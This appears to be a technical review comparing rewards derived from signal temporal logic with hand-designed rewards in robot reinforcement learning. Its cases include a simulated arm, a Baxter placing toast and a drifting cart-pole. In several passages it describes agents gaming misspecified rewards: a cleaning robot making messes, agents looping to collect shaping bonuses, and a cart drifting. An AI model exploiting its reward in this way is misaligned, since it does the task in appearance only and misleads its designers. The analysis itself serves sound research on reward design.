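# Rewards derived from temporal logic compared with hand-designed rewards in robot learning and driving

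## The two kinds of reward and how they can be compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as a robot arm's joint angles and gripper position, and picks an action. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. One run, from a starting state to a time limit or some other end, is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The agent also receives a number, the reward, after each step or sometimes only at the end of the episode. Training changes the policy to increase the average return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just under 1, often 0.99.

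The reward is the agent's only information about what people want, and a robot will do whatever increases its reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) repeats the stock example of an office-cleaning robot that can learn to make messes because it gets points for clearing them up.

Engineers usually write the reward by hand. Such a hand-designed reward is typically a weighted sum of distances, penalties and bonuses. For a simulated arm that had to reach a goal past two obstacles, Li and colleagues used a common form:

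reward per step = −c₁ × (distance to goal) + c₂ × (sum of distances to the obstacles)

Nothing in the task fixes the weights c₁ and c₂. The designer tries values, looks at what the robot learns, and tries others.

For a logical reward, the designer instead writes a specification, a statement of what the robot must do, and a fixed procedure turns it into a number. Specifications are written in temporal logics, formal languages that express claims about behaviour over time, such as "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the goal". The hope is that the designer can then skip the tuning. Testing this means comparing robots that learned from different rewards, and the choice of measure matters a good deal.

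### From a formula to a number

Most logical rewards tried on robots build on signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for real-valued signals. Its smallest statement is the predicate, a threshold on a measured quantity, such as "distance to goal is under 0.2 m". Predicates can be combined with "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. "Always φ" holds if φ is true at every step, and "eventually φ" holds if φ is true at at least one step. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ comes true at some step and φ is true at every step before that.

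A reward that is only true or false gives an untrained robot little to learn from, because nearly all its attempts come out false and the reward doesn't show which came closest to satisfying the formula. Robustness is a number calculated from the formula's predicates that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it so that its size reflects how strong the satisfaction or violation is. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as approximately the distance the signal could shift before the true or false result changes.

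| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x < k | k − x |
| x > k | x − k |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ over the steps |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ over the steps |
| φ until ψ | for each step t, the smaller of ψ at t and the lowest φ before t; then the largest of these |

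Li and colleagues give the example of "eventually x < 10" and a two-step signal that goes from 11 to 5. The margins are −1 and 5, and the larger is 5, so the signal satisfies the formula by a margin of 5. The rule for "always" follows from the rule for "eventually", since "always φ" means "not eventually not φ" and −max(−x) equals min(x). *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) defines both operators from "until" in this way, but its "until" is slightly stricter than the one in the table because φ must still hold at the step where ψ becomes true.

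Temporal operators in STL can carry time limits, as in "eventually, within 5 seconds". Li and colleagues object that STL requires a limit on every operator. A designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to guess how long opening the door should take, and if the guess were too short for the hardware, the robot could not learn a task it is able to do. Their own language, Truncated Linear Temporal Logic (TLTL), does not require time limits. The objection is less serious in practice, because researchers can use a part of STL that has no limits, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* does.

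### Two paths past an obstacle

Suppose a robot must come within 0.2 m of a goal and never touch an obstacle. The specification is "eventually (distance < 0.2) and always (clearance > 0)". Clearance is the distance to the obstacle's surface, and it is negative when the robot is inside the obstacle. Negative values occur in training. Li and colleagues let their simulated arm pass through obstacles with a penalty, because they found the arm learned better that way than when each contact ended the episode.

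Over three steps, path A is 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 m from the goal, with clearances from the obstacle of 0.3, −0.05 and 0.4 m. It reaches the goal but clips the obstacle at the second step. Path B is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.15 m from the goal, with clearances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 m, so it reaches the goal without touching the obstacle.

For A, the margins to the goal threshold are −0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, and "eventually" takes the largest, 0.1. "Always" takes the smallest obstacle clearance, −0.05. "And" takes the smaller of those two results, so the robustness of A is −0.05. For B, the same steps give 0.05 for the goal and 0.2 for the obstacle, so its robustness is 0.05. The signs match the outcomes, since A fails and B succeeds.

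The two paths can also be scored with a hand-designed reward that equals, at each step, c times the clearance minus the distance to the goal. Path A totals −1.6 + 0.65c and path B totals −1.95 + 0.8c. Path A therefore scores higher when c is below 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33, so training with c = 1 would encourage the agent to clip the obstacle.

Raising c helps only up to a point. A robot that never moves keeps a distance of 1.0 and a clearance of 0.3 throughout, so its total reward is −3 + 0.9c. When c exceeds 10.5, this is higher than the total for path B, and the robot does best by staying still.

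| | A (clips obstacle) | B (clean) | Stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.8 |
| Weighted sum, c = 1 | −0.95 | −1.15 | −2.1 |
| Weighted sum, c = 5 | 1.65 | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Weighted sum, c = 12 | 6.2 | 7.65 | 7.8 |

A designer could choose a different reward. Li and colleagues also tried a stepwise reward of +5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. It correctly ranks B above A, with totals of 5 and 3. But if there is a fourth step, in which A rests at the goal while a slower B is just arriving, A gets 8 and B gets 5. The collision penalty has to outweigh the extra reward from arriving sooner, and how large it must be depends on the layout of the obstacles and the length of the episode. The logical formula doesn't weigh collisions against time in this way.

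Robustness has its own weakness, called masking. Because it is a minimum, it depends only on the worst requirement, and changes in the others don't show. Suppose a path never comes nearer to the goal than 0.8 m, so its goal part is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the path grazes the obstacle by 0.05 m, the robustness is the smaller of −0.6 and −0.05, which is −0.6. If it goes half a metre into the obstacle, the robustness is the smaller of −0.6 and −0.5, which is still −0.6. The agent gets no signal about a graze of 0.05 m until it has learned to come within 0.25 m of the goal, whereas the weighted sum responds to every centimetre of clearance from the first episode.

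Researchers disagree about how bad this masking is. Li and colleagues consider it a benefit because only the bottleneck requirement affects the reward at any moment, so the agent works on whatever holds it back most. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, blame masking for the trouble that logical rewards have with long lists of requirements, and think the problem persists even after careful rescaling of the signals. The two views are compatible if the effect of masking depends on the number of requirements. Working on the worse of two requirements is sensible, but with seven, an agent can spend most of its training with six of them having no effect on the reward.

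Units matter for the same reason. If clearance is measured in centimetres and goal distance in metres, the grazing path that stops 0.8 m short now scores −5, and this score masks its progress towards the goal instead. The change of units doesn't affect the sign of a robustness value, so the verdict stays correct, but it does change the learning signal. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and normalised their predicates by hand. A logical reward therefore still needs some tuning, in the scales and thresholds of its predicates.

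### When the reward arrives

The hand-designed sum gives the agent a reward at every step. Robustness is computed over a whole trajectory, so the simplest logical reward, the TLTL reward of Li and colleagues, comes only once, at the end of the episode. An agent that receives −0.05 after two hundred steps has to work out which of its actions were at fault. This credit-assignment problem slows learning.

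If the reward after each step is the robustness of the path so far, it can rise even when the robot hits an obstacle. For path A the rewards are −0.8, −0.3 and −0.05, and the collision happens at the second step. The reward still rises there because the goal part is the worse of the two and masks the collision. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses one repair, which replaces the single value with an interval that must contain the final robustness whatever happens next. After A's second step the upper end of that interval is −0.05, and no later success can raise it.

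A deeper mismatch is that standard algorithms assume the reward depends only on the current state and action, while a temporal logic reward can also depend on earlier steps. At its third step, path A is 0.1 m from the goal with 0.4 m of clearance, which looks perfect, but the episode has already failed. To make sense of the reward, the agent would need a memory of earlier steps as part of its state. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that expanding the state this way becomes intractable for long specifications with nested operators.

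Two later designs give a reward at every step. Bounded horizon nominal robustness (BHNR) computes robustness over a short sliding window. Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) ranks safety first, then reaching the target, then comfort. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues argue in *HPRS* (2025), the journal version of their 2021 paper, that windows only partly solve the problem.

Summing windowed values can rank paths wrongly. With a window of one step, path A collects −0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −1.0 and path B collects −0.8 − 0.6 + 0.05 = −1.35, so path A again ranks higher even though it collides. A real window is longer than one step, but any sum of windowed values, unlike the robustness of the whole path, lets a good stretch make up for a bad one.

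### Potential-based shaping

HPRS relies on an older result about how to add guidance to a reward without changing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. Minus the distance to the goal is a typical choice. On each move from state s to state s′ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

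F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with the direct method, which pays for the value of Φ itself: the potential-based bonus pays for improvement in Φ.

The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If every terminal state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy.

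Suppose two paths each have three states, the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the third state ends the episode with potential zero. Path A earns 0.505 and then 0.5, while path B earns 0.208 and then 0.8. Path A earns more of its reward on the first step, but after discounting both totals are exactly 1.0, so neither path has an overall advantage.

If the terminal potential is left at minus the final distance, A's total becomes 0.902 against 0.853 for B, which slightly rewards ending close to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately accepts such a bias to get a stronger effect on learning speed. The shaping term must also include the discount factor. The 2021 version of HPRS uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without γ, and Berducci and colleagues state the guarantee for undiscounted returns, yet their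 training settings list γ as 0.99. With that mismatch, the two totals are 0.995 and 0.992, a tiny gap that can grow with the length of the episode.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus can change which policy is best. The usual failure is that the agent repeats a loop to collect the bonus. If a robot earns a bonus for approaching the goal and gets no penalty for retreating, it can move back and forth between 1.0 m and 0.5 m from the goal until the episode ends, earning 0.5 on each lap. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports 20 training runs with a bonus of this kind on small grid mazes, and the agents did not learn the task in any of them.

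A guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not determine how quickly or safely the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that theory explains much less about when shaping makes a task easier to learn than about when it preserves the solution. In the grid experiments, with ten independent training runs per condition, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance to the goal gave no detectable gain over no shaping and caused more than twice as many lava deaths early in training.

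Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the deaths from the formula. Potentials are negative everywhere except at terminal states, where they are zero. Lava is terminal, so stepping into it gives a bonus. Halfway along the route that bonus is about +0.5, against about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The discounted bonus over a whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava never becomes the best choice, but a nearly random agent has not yet learned this. These are toy mazes, and the effect may differ in size on a robot. But it follows from the formula, so it matters for any comparison that counts collisions during training.

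### What to measure

If one robot learns from the weighted sum and another from robustness, comparing their returns doesn't show which robot is better. With c = 1, the same path A scores −0.95 under the sum and −0.05 under robustness. Ng and colleagues recall that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so a designer can make a return a hundred times larger without improving the robot. Li and colleagues call the comparison of returns on different scales "meaningless", and Berducci and colleagues likewise ask for an external measure, separate from the training rewards. The studies of logical rewards use three such measures, and each biases the comparison in some way.

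Li and colleagues compared policies by the robustness of the specification. They trained each policy on its own reward, collected the trajectories, and computed the robustness of each one. They chose this measure because the meaning of a hand-designed reward shifts with its coefficients, while a robustness above zero guarantees that the robot did the task. The measure favours the logical reward, since one group of policies has trained on the same quantity used to compare them. Mean robustness can also be positive when some episodes fail. Three episodes at 0.3 and one at −0.4 have a mean of 0.125, although one episode in four broke the specification.

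Success and violation rates avoid that by counting episodes. Berducci and colleagues ran each trained policy for 50 random episodes and reported how often it met the safety requirements, how often it also reached the target, and how often it met the comfort requirements as well. The joint counts are necessary because a robot that stays put always meets the safety requirements. To follow progress during training, they also combined the classes into one score. An episode gets 1 point if it is safe, half a point if it reaches the target, and up to a quarter point for the share of time in which the comfort requirements hold. Leaving comfort aside, path B scores 1.5, the robot that stays put 1.0, and path A 0.5.

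Robustness puts A (−0.05) far above staying put (−0.8), so the two measures differ on which failure is worse. The score puts safety before reaching the target, as HPRS does, which favours HPRS over rewards that weigh the two differently. Plain success and safety rates are more neutral, but they depend on the thresholds in the specification. A policy trained on a hand-designed distance reward that consistently stops 0.21 m from the goal has a success rate of zero, and one that clears the obstacle by a millimetre counts as fully safe.

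Normalised return instead scores every policy by its return under one reference reward, usually the expert reward (the hand-designed reward that ships with the simulation environment), rescaled so that a weak baseline sits at 0 and a strong policy at 1. The theory of shaping gives some support for this, since, as Bahrpeyma explains, the agent trains on the modified reward but is still evaluated on the original. Normalised return favours the hand-designed reward for the same reason that robustness favours the logical one. If the expert reward were the weighted sum with c = 1, and the robot that stays put scored 0 and path A scored 1, then path B would score only 0.83, even though it is the only one of the three that completes the task.

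## A robot arm that places toast: robustness of the whole episode as reward

Li and colleagues made the first comparison of the two kinds of reward on a physical robot arm. They put the paper online in December 2016 and presented it at IROS, a large robotics conference, in September 2017. They trained a simulated arm on two tasks, then had a Baxter, a commercial two-armed robot, learn to put a piece of bread in a toaster. For each task they trained once with the TLTL reward, which is the robustness of the whole episode, and again with hand-designed rewards. According to them, nobody had yet used temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions. The work was small by later standards. The Baxter learned from 800 episodes of about six seconds each, and its policy was a set of linear controllers, with no neural network.

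### How the arm learned

The learning algorithm was relative entropy policy search (REPS). The policy has a separate rule for each time step, which sets the command to a fixed linear function of the state plus an offset and random noise. The noise makes the episodes in a batch differ slightly. After each batch, REPS gives episode i a weight proportional to exp(Rᵢ/η), where Rᵢ is the episode's return. The new offset at each time step is the weighted average of the offsets in the batch, and their weighted spread determines the new noise level. A separate calculation sets η to keep the new policy close to the old one.

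In the obstacle example, the clean path has robustness 0.05, the path that clips the obstacle has −0.05, and staying put has −0.8. With η = 0.1, their weights are about 73%, 27% and almost 0%, so the next batch will mostly resemble the clean path.

This algorithm uses one number per episode, so a reward that arrives only at the end doesn't hurt it. It also doesn't need the reward's gradient, which helps because the minima and maxima in ordinary robustness make the optimisation landscape non-smooth, as the Boston University dissertation *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* points out. The algorithm therefore suited the logical reward. To give the hand-designed rewards a fairer chance, Li and colleagues also ran them with a step-based version of REPS, which weights each time step by the reward still to come after it.

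One version of the preprint proposed spreading the logical reward over the episode. After each step the agent would receive the change in the robustness of the path so far, which Li and colleagues called one-step robustness. These changes add up to the final robustness minus the first value, so the total still ranks episodes correctly. But masking makes the individual rewards misleading. The path that clips the obstacle would receive +0.5 and then +0.25, with the larger reward at the step where it collides. The conference paper omits the idea, and the experiments below all use the robustness of the whole episode.

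### Two tasks for a simulated arm

The simulated arm has three joints and moves in a plane. It observes its joint angles, joint velocities and hand position, and sets the joint velocities, to which the simulator adds random noise.

In the first task the hand must reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. The specification is

eventually always (distance to goal < 0.2) and always (outside both obstacles)

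The first half is meant to express "get to the goal and stay there", but in an episode of fixed length it only requires the arm to be at the goal at the last step. To score "eventually always", the robustness calculation finds the lowest goal margin from each step to the end, then takes the largest of these values. If the margins are −0.8, 0.05, −0.3 and 0.1, the lowest values are −0.8, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.1, and the largest of these is 0.1. The result is always the margin at the last step, because every minimum includes that step and the last minimum includes only that step. An arm that wanders for 199 steps and reaches the goal on the 200th therefore scores as well as one that arrives early and stays.

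The baselines were the distance reward from the previous section, with weights c₁ for the goal and c₂ for the obstacles, and the stepwise reward of +5, −2 or 0.

In the second task there are three obstacles, and the hand must visit three goals in a fixed order. Here the formula has five parts joined by "and":

- visit the first goal, then the second, then the third;
- stay out of the second and third goals until the hand has visited the first;
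- stay out of the third goal until the hand has visited the second;
- after a visit to any goal, from the next step on, never be at that goal again;
- always stay outside the obstacles.

TLTL has a "then" operator, and "φ then ψ" holds if ψ is true at some step and φ was true at least once before it. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness consists of nested minima and maxima, which a person would struggle to design but the computer derives from the formula.

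The stepwise reward for this task gave +5 for a goal in the right order, −5 for a goal in the wrong order and −2 inside an obstacle. The distance reward was

reward per step = −c₁ × (distance to next goal) + c₂ × (sum of distances to the other two goals) + c₃ × (sum of distances to the three obstacles)

A record of the goals already visited, which Li and colleagues added to the state, determined which goal was next.

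| | One goal | Three goals in order | Toast, on the Baxter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 500 | 100 |
| Iterations | 200 | 500 | 80 |
| Episodes per iteration | 30 (text) or 20 (caption) | 30 (text) or 20 (caption) | 10 |
| Weights of the distance reward | grid search | grid search | tuned by hand |

The preprint gives two conflicting batch sizes for the simulations, 30 trajectories per iteration in the text and 20 in the caption under the learning curves. The conference paper gives only 20. If every reward had the same batch size, the discrepancy doesn't favour any of them, but it leaves the learning speed uncertain. The first task took either 4,000 or 6,000 episodes, and the second either 10,000 or 15,000.

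Li and colleagues trained each combination of reward and algorithm with four seeds and plotted the mean and variance of the results. For the distance rewards, they searched a grid of weights and reported the best outcome. They evaluated all the policies by TLTL robustness.

On the single-goal task, learning worked about as well with a well-tuned distance reward as with the TLTL reward. On the three-goal task, the TLTL reward did better by what Li and colleagues call a considerable margin. The stepwise reward did not produce a useful policy, which they attribute to its sparsity. With step-based REPS, learning from the hand-designed rewards was only slightly faster and steadier, so the choice of algorithm probably explains little of the gap.

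The learning curves also leave out the training needed to tune the weights in the distance reward. Trying every combination of five values for each of three weights would take 125 rounds of training before the one in the chart. Li and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried, but the TLTL reward had no such weights to tune.

### The strength of the rivals in simulation

The distance reward for the single-goal task can increase as the hand moves away from the goal. If the hand moves one centimetre away from the goal and from both obstacles, the reward falls by c₁ for the goal and rises by 2c₂ for the obstacles. When 2c₂ exceeds c₁, the reward keeps increasing as the hand retreats from all three, up to the limit of the arm's reach.

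If 2c₂ is smaller than c₁, the reward is highest at the goal, but the obstacles have a weak effect. Each centimetre the hand moves along the straight line to the goal adds c₁ to the reward. It brings the hand at most one centimetre closer to each obstacle, which subtracts at most 2c₂. The reward therefore rises all the way to the goal, even if the line runs through an obstacle. A detour can still collect more reward over the whole episode because it keeps the hand further from the obstacles for part of the way. The tuned reward performed well, so the grid search presumably found weights for which a detour did collect more.

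The distance reward for the three-goal task encourages distance in two ways instead of one. Moving away from everything now gains 2c₂ + 3c₃, so the goal weight c₁ must be larger to compensate.

A worse problem is that the reward drops whenever the hand reaches a goal. Suppose a visit counts at a distance of 0.2, and the second goal is 1.0 away from the hand. Just before the visit to the first goal, the goal terms are −0.2c₁ for the first goal and +1.0c₂ for the second. Just after it, the second goal becomes the target, and the terms are −1.0c₁ for the second goal and +0.2c₂ for the first. The reward per step has fallen by 0.8(c₁ + c₂), since the terms for the third goal and the obstacles haven't changed. A hand that hovers just outside the first goal avoids this loss. Whether hovering earns more over the whole episode depends on how many steps remain and on the reward after the third goal,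 but a designer would not want this trade-off to exist.

The obvious way to repair the distance reward would be to add a bonus for each goal. The stepwise reward had these bonuses but did not guide the hand between goals, as the distance reward did. Engineers commonly add the two together, but Li and colleagues did not test that combination. On the ordered task, the TLTL reward beat each of them separately, but this doesn't show how it would have compared with their sum.

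Comparing the rewards by robustness favours the TLTL reward on the single-goal task. The goal margin is 0.2 minus the distance to the goal's centre, so robustness reaches its maximum of 0.2 only if the hand ends exactly at the centre. The stepwise reward is +5 anywhere within 0.2 of the centre. A policy that always stops at a distance of 0.19 therefore completes the task and receives the most reward it can per step, yet its robustness is at most 0.01. The distance reward is summed over all 200 steps, so it favours arriving early, which robustness doesn't measure.

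On the ordered task, robustness can penalize an arm that did the right thing. The formula's fourth part is meant to stop the arm from revisiting goals. As written, it also forbids the hand from being at a goal for two steps in a row, because once the hand has been there for one step, it must never be there again. Suppose the hand spends three steps in a goal region, at distances 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15 from the centre. The margins are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, and the robustness of the fourth part is −0.05. The whole episode then scores at most −0.05, even if the hand visited all three goals in order and touched nothing. To score above zero, the hand must cross each region so quickly, or so close to its edge, that only one time step falls inside.

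If the training code followed the printed formula, only the TLTL learner had an incentive to make these one-step visits. This could explain part of the gap between the learning curves, but the curves don't show how much. Li and colleagues did not count how many episodes visited the goals in the right order without a collision, which would have been a neutral measure.

### Toast

The physical experiment tests whether the robot can learn when to let go, which the simulated arm did not have to learn. Twenty times a second, the policy sets the velocities of the Baxter arm's seven joints and a desired gripper opening from 0 (fully closed) to 100. The robot observes its joint angles and velocities, its gripper opening, and the position and orientation of its hand. Cameras track the hand but not the bread.

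The specification requires that the hand never enter the region of the table or the toaster, and that it eventually reach the slot. The gripper must stay closed until the hand reaches the slot, and must be open from the next step onwards. Each region is a box defined by limits on the hand's three coordinates, and the hand must have the right orientation when it lets go.

The rival reward was

reward per step = −c₁ × (distance to slot) + c₂ × (distance to toaster) − c₃ × (gripper error)

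The gripper error is the gripper's opening until the hand has come within 3 cm of the centre of the slot, so it is lowest when the gripper is closed. For the rest of the episode it is 100 minus the opening, so it is lowest when the gripper is open. This switch gives the hand-designed reward the same memory as the formula. An exhaustive search on the physical robot was not feasible, so Li and colleagues tuned the three weights by hand and reported the best outcome. One full round of training took 80 iterations of 10 episodes, or about 80 minutes of motion, not counting resets.

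The learning curves, again measured in robustness, show the TLTL reward well ahead. Li and colleagues then ran ten placements with each final policy. The policy trained with the TLTL reward succeeded in all ten. The other policy never learned the timing of the gripper and failed the task.

These ten placements are the best evidence in the study, because neither reward directly measured success at placing toast. But ten trials are few, and a policy that succeeds 74% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten. More importantly, the trials test only one trained policy, and training again could have produced a different one. Li and colleagues mention seeds only for the simulated tasks.

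They attribute the hand-designed reward's failure to its dependence on the relative size of the weights. If c₁ is much larger than the other two, the robot concentrates on reaching the slot and neglects the gripper and the toaster. They also argue that a penalty for hitting the toaster should matter only on contact, and that the minimum in the robustness ensures this automatically.

The printed reward increases as the hand approaches the slot and as it moves away from the toaster, but the slot is part of the toaster. Moving a centimetre towards both adds c₁ to the reward and subtracts c₂. If c₂ is larger than c₁, the best move is to back away.

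The 3 cm switch creates a second problem. A hand that stops just outside the switching distance with its gripper closed has no gripper error, and the penalty for its distance to the slot is only 0.03c₁ per step, with distances in metres. Moving on to the centre removes at most that penalty from each remaining step, or 1.5c₁ over fifty steps. But after the switch, each step with the gripper still closed adds a penalty of 100c₃, so even one such step outweighs the whole gain unless c₁ is at least 67 times c₃. With equal weights, the robot gets the most reward by waiting beside the slot and never letting go of the bread.

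That would look just like a failure to learn gripper timing. Li and colleagues don't report the weights they chose, so this is only a possible cause. A small enough c₃ avoids the problem. With c₃ at a thousandth of c₁, the penalty for a step with the gripper closed is 0.1c₁, and the robot earns more reward by entering the slot and opening its gripper. So the hand-designed reward could probably have ranked the right behaviour first, but the experiment shows that a limited amount of manual tuning didn't achieve this.

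The logical reward had the same difficulty with units, since the gripper's scale runs to 100 and the distances are fractions of a metre. Li and colleagues solved it in advance for that reward by rescaling the gripper predicates to match the others, but for the competing reward they left it to the search for c₃. The experiment therefore partly compared two ways of handling the same unit conversion.

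### The manual work behind the logical reward

Without the rescaling, the logical reward would probably have failed as well. If "closed" means an opening below 10 and the gripper is at 50 on the way to the slot, the margin for that requirement is −40. A hand that ends up 0.3 m from the slot has a margin of about −0.3. The reward is the smaller of the two, so it stays at −40 whether or not the hand gets closer. The robot would learn nothing about position until its gripper was within a fraction of a point of the threshold. Li and colleagues normalised by hand and suggested automating this in future work.

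They also removed the toaster during training so that the arm could pass through its space with a penalty, as in simulation. The robustness supplied this penalty, which grew as the hand moved deeper into the space. The table stayed in place, and a collision with it started a new episode. This was a sensible way to protect the toaster and the robot, but the experiment can't show how safely either reward trains an arm among real obstacles. They also don't report how often the arm entered the toaster region or hit the table.

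The formula also put no limit on the effort of the joints, and in the conference paper Li and colleagues mention that the trained arm quivered slightly as a result. They suggest adding bounds on the actions to the formula. The rival reward had no term for effort either, so this doesn't count against logical rewards in particular. Still, a robot trained on a specification can move in ways its designers didn't want whenever they forget to write down a requirement, and each requirement they add puts one more term into the minimum.

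The requirement on the gripper is also stricter than it looks. The gripper must be closed on every step before the hand reaches the slot, and open from the step after it arrives. At twenty commands a second, it has two steps, or a tenth of a second, to go from one threshold to the other. Whether it can do this depends on the thresholds, which Li and colleagues chose but don't give values for. A successful placement may therefore not have a robustness above zero.

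The preprint also has an error in its equation for the robustness of the toast formula. At each step, the robustness of "never in the table region or the toaster region" should be the smaller of the two clearances, because −max(a, b) equals min(−a, −b), but the printed equation takes the larger. Suppose the hand is 5 cm inside the toaster region and 20 cm above the table. The clearances are −0.05 and 0.20, so the correct value is −0.05, which indicates a violation. The printed equation gives 0.20. If the two regions don't overlap, the hand can never be inside both, so the avoidance part of the printed equation can never become negative.

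This may be a misprint. Li and colleagues describe a penalty that grows as the hand goes deeper into the toaster region, which the printed equation could not produce. They also state that the robustness comes automatically from the formula, and a correct program would take the minimum. But the preprint doesn't establish what the training code did, and the conference paper omits the equation for lack of space. If the code did take the maximum, neither the TLTL reward nor the yardstick penalized hitting the toaster, and nobody would have seen the arm hit it because the toaster was out of the way during training.

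The group's next paper, *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017), has a similar slip. It replaced minima and maxima with smooth approximations so that an algorithm could follow the slope of the robustness. One task for a simulated car was "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the obstacle". The smoothed formula for "eventually" should take a soft maximum over the time steps, but the printed equation puts the goal margins of all the steps into a single soft minimum, which is the score for being at the goal all the time. Again, the code may use a different equation. Programs that compute robustness directly from a formula leave less room for such errors, and *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) used one, RTAMT, to re-test the TLTL reward.

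The 2017 paper cites the toast study as showing that REPS with robustness outperforms heuristic rewards, but doesn't mention that a tuned distance reward did about as well on the simpler task. It compares the new algorithm only with REPS trained on robustness, and again measures performance by robustness. Its experiments include no hand-designed reward, so they add no evidence on whether the logical reward is better. The group later returned to robots in Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*.

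## Quadrotor flight and pole balancing: robustness over a sliding window

Li and colleagues' arm could learn from one reward per episode, but most deep reinforcement learning algorithms do better with a reward at each step. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh proposed a way to provide one in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (IROS 2019). They objected to computing robustness over the whole episode because the single value, good or bad, influences every state equally. In a two-page abstract from earlier that year, *Structured Reward Functions using STL*, they also rejected computing robustness over the path so far, because it depends on an arbitrarily long history and many algorithms learn from a fixed number of steps.

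Their alternative was bounded horizon nominal robustness (BHNR). They compared it with hand-designed rewards in two simulations, one of a pole balancing on a cart and one of a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) flying to a goal.

### How BHNR rewards each step

BHNR applies to formulas that begin with "always" or "eventually" without a time limit, such as "always φ". The calculation has four steps:

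1. Record a fixed number of steps of the trajectory, the window.
2. Drop the outer operator, which leaves φ.
3. For each step in the window, compute the robustness of φ on the stretch from that step to the window's end.
4. Give that number to the agent as the reward for the step.

Suppose φ is "eventually within 0.05 m of the goal", and a drone passes the goal at the third step of a four-step window.

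| Step | Distance (m) | Margin | Best margin from here to the end = reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Steps 1 and 2 get credit for the arrival that follows them, so the agent can learn that they were useful before the episode ends. Step 4 gets a negative reward partly because the window stops there. If the drone returned to the goal at step 5, a longer window would have made the reward for step 4 positive.

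Because the calculation drops the outer operator, "always φ" and "eventually φ" produce the same rewards. In both cases the agent does best by satisfying φ at as many steps as possible, which fits "always" better than "eventually".

The designer also has to choose the window's length. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used 15 steps for the cart and 100 for the quadrotor, but don't explain either choice or say whether successive windows overlap. The quadrotor's learning algorithm collected data in stretches of 100 steps, so each stretch was probably one window.

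### The drifting cart

In the cart-pole problem, a cart with a pole hinged on top runs along a track, and at every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh trained their agents with double DQN, which estimates each action's discounted future reward and picks the action with the higher estimate. The hand-designed reward was +1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation page gives a track limit of 2.4 units and a maximum episode length of 500 steps. A copy of the environment's code on docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, uses steps of 0.02 seconds, so a full episode lasts 10 seconds.

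This reward doesn't depend on the cart's speed. A cart that creeps sideways at 0.2 units per second covers 2 units in 10 seconds and collects the same 500 points as a cart that stays in place. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that trained agents typically drift in this way, and note that gradual drift can be unsafe in a physical system. They call it reward hacking, which means collecting reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. The label is a little harsh, since the pole stays up for the whole episode, as the benchmark requires, but the drift would be a problem for a designer who wanted the controller to run for an hour.

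The discount factor in these experiments, 0.95, also does little to discourage drift. An agent that balances forever has a discounted return of 20. An agent that drifts past the limit after 100 steps, or 2 seconds, still gets about 19.9, because a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.6% of its value. Even a fast drift lowers the return by less than 1% until the agent is close to the limit.

The logical reward came from this formula:

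always ((eventually speed < 0.01) and (angle < 2°) and (distance from centre < 0.5))

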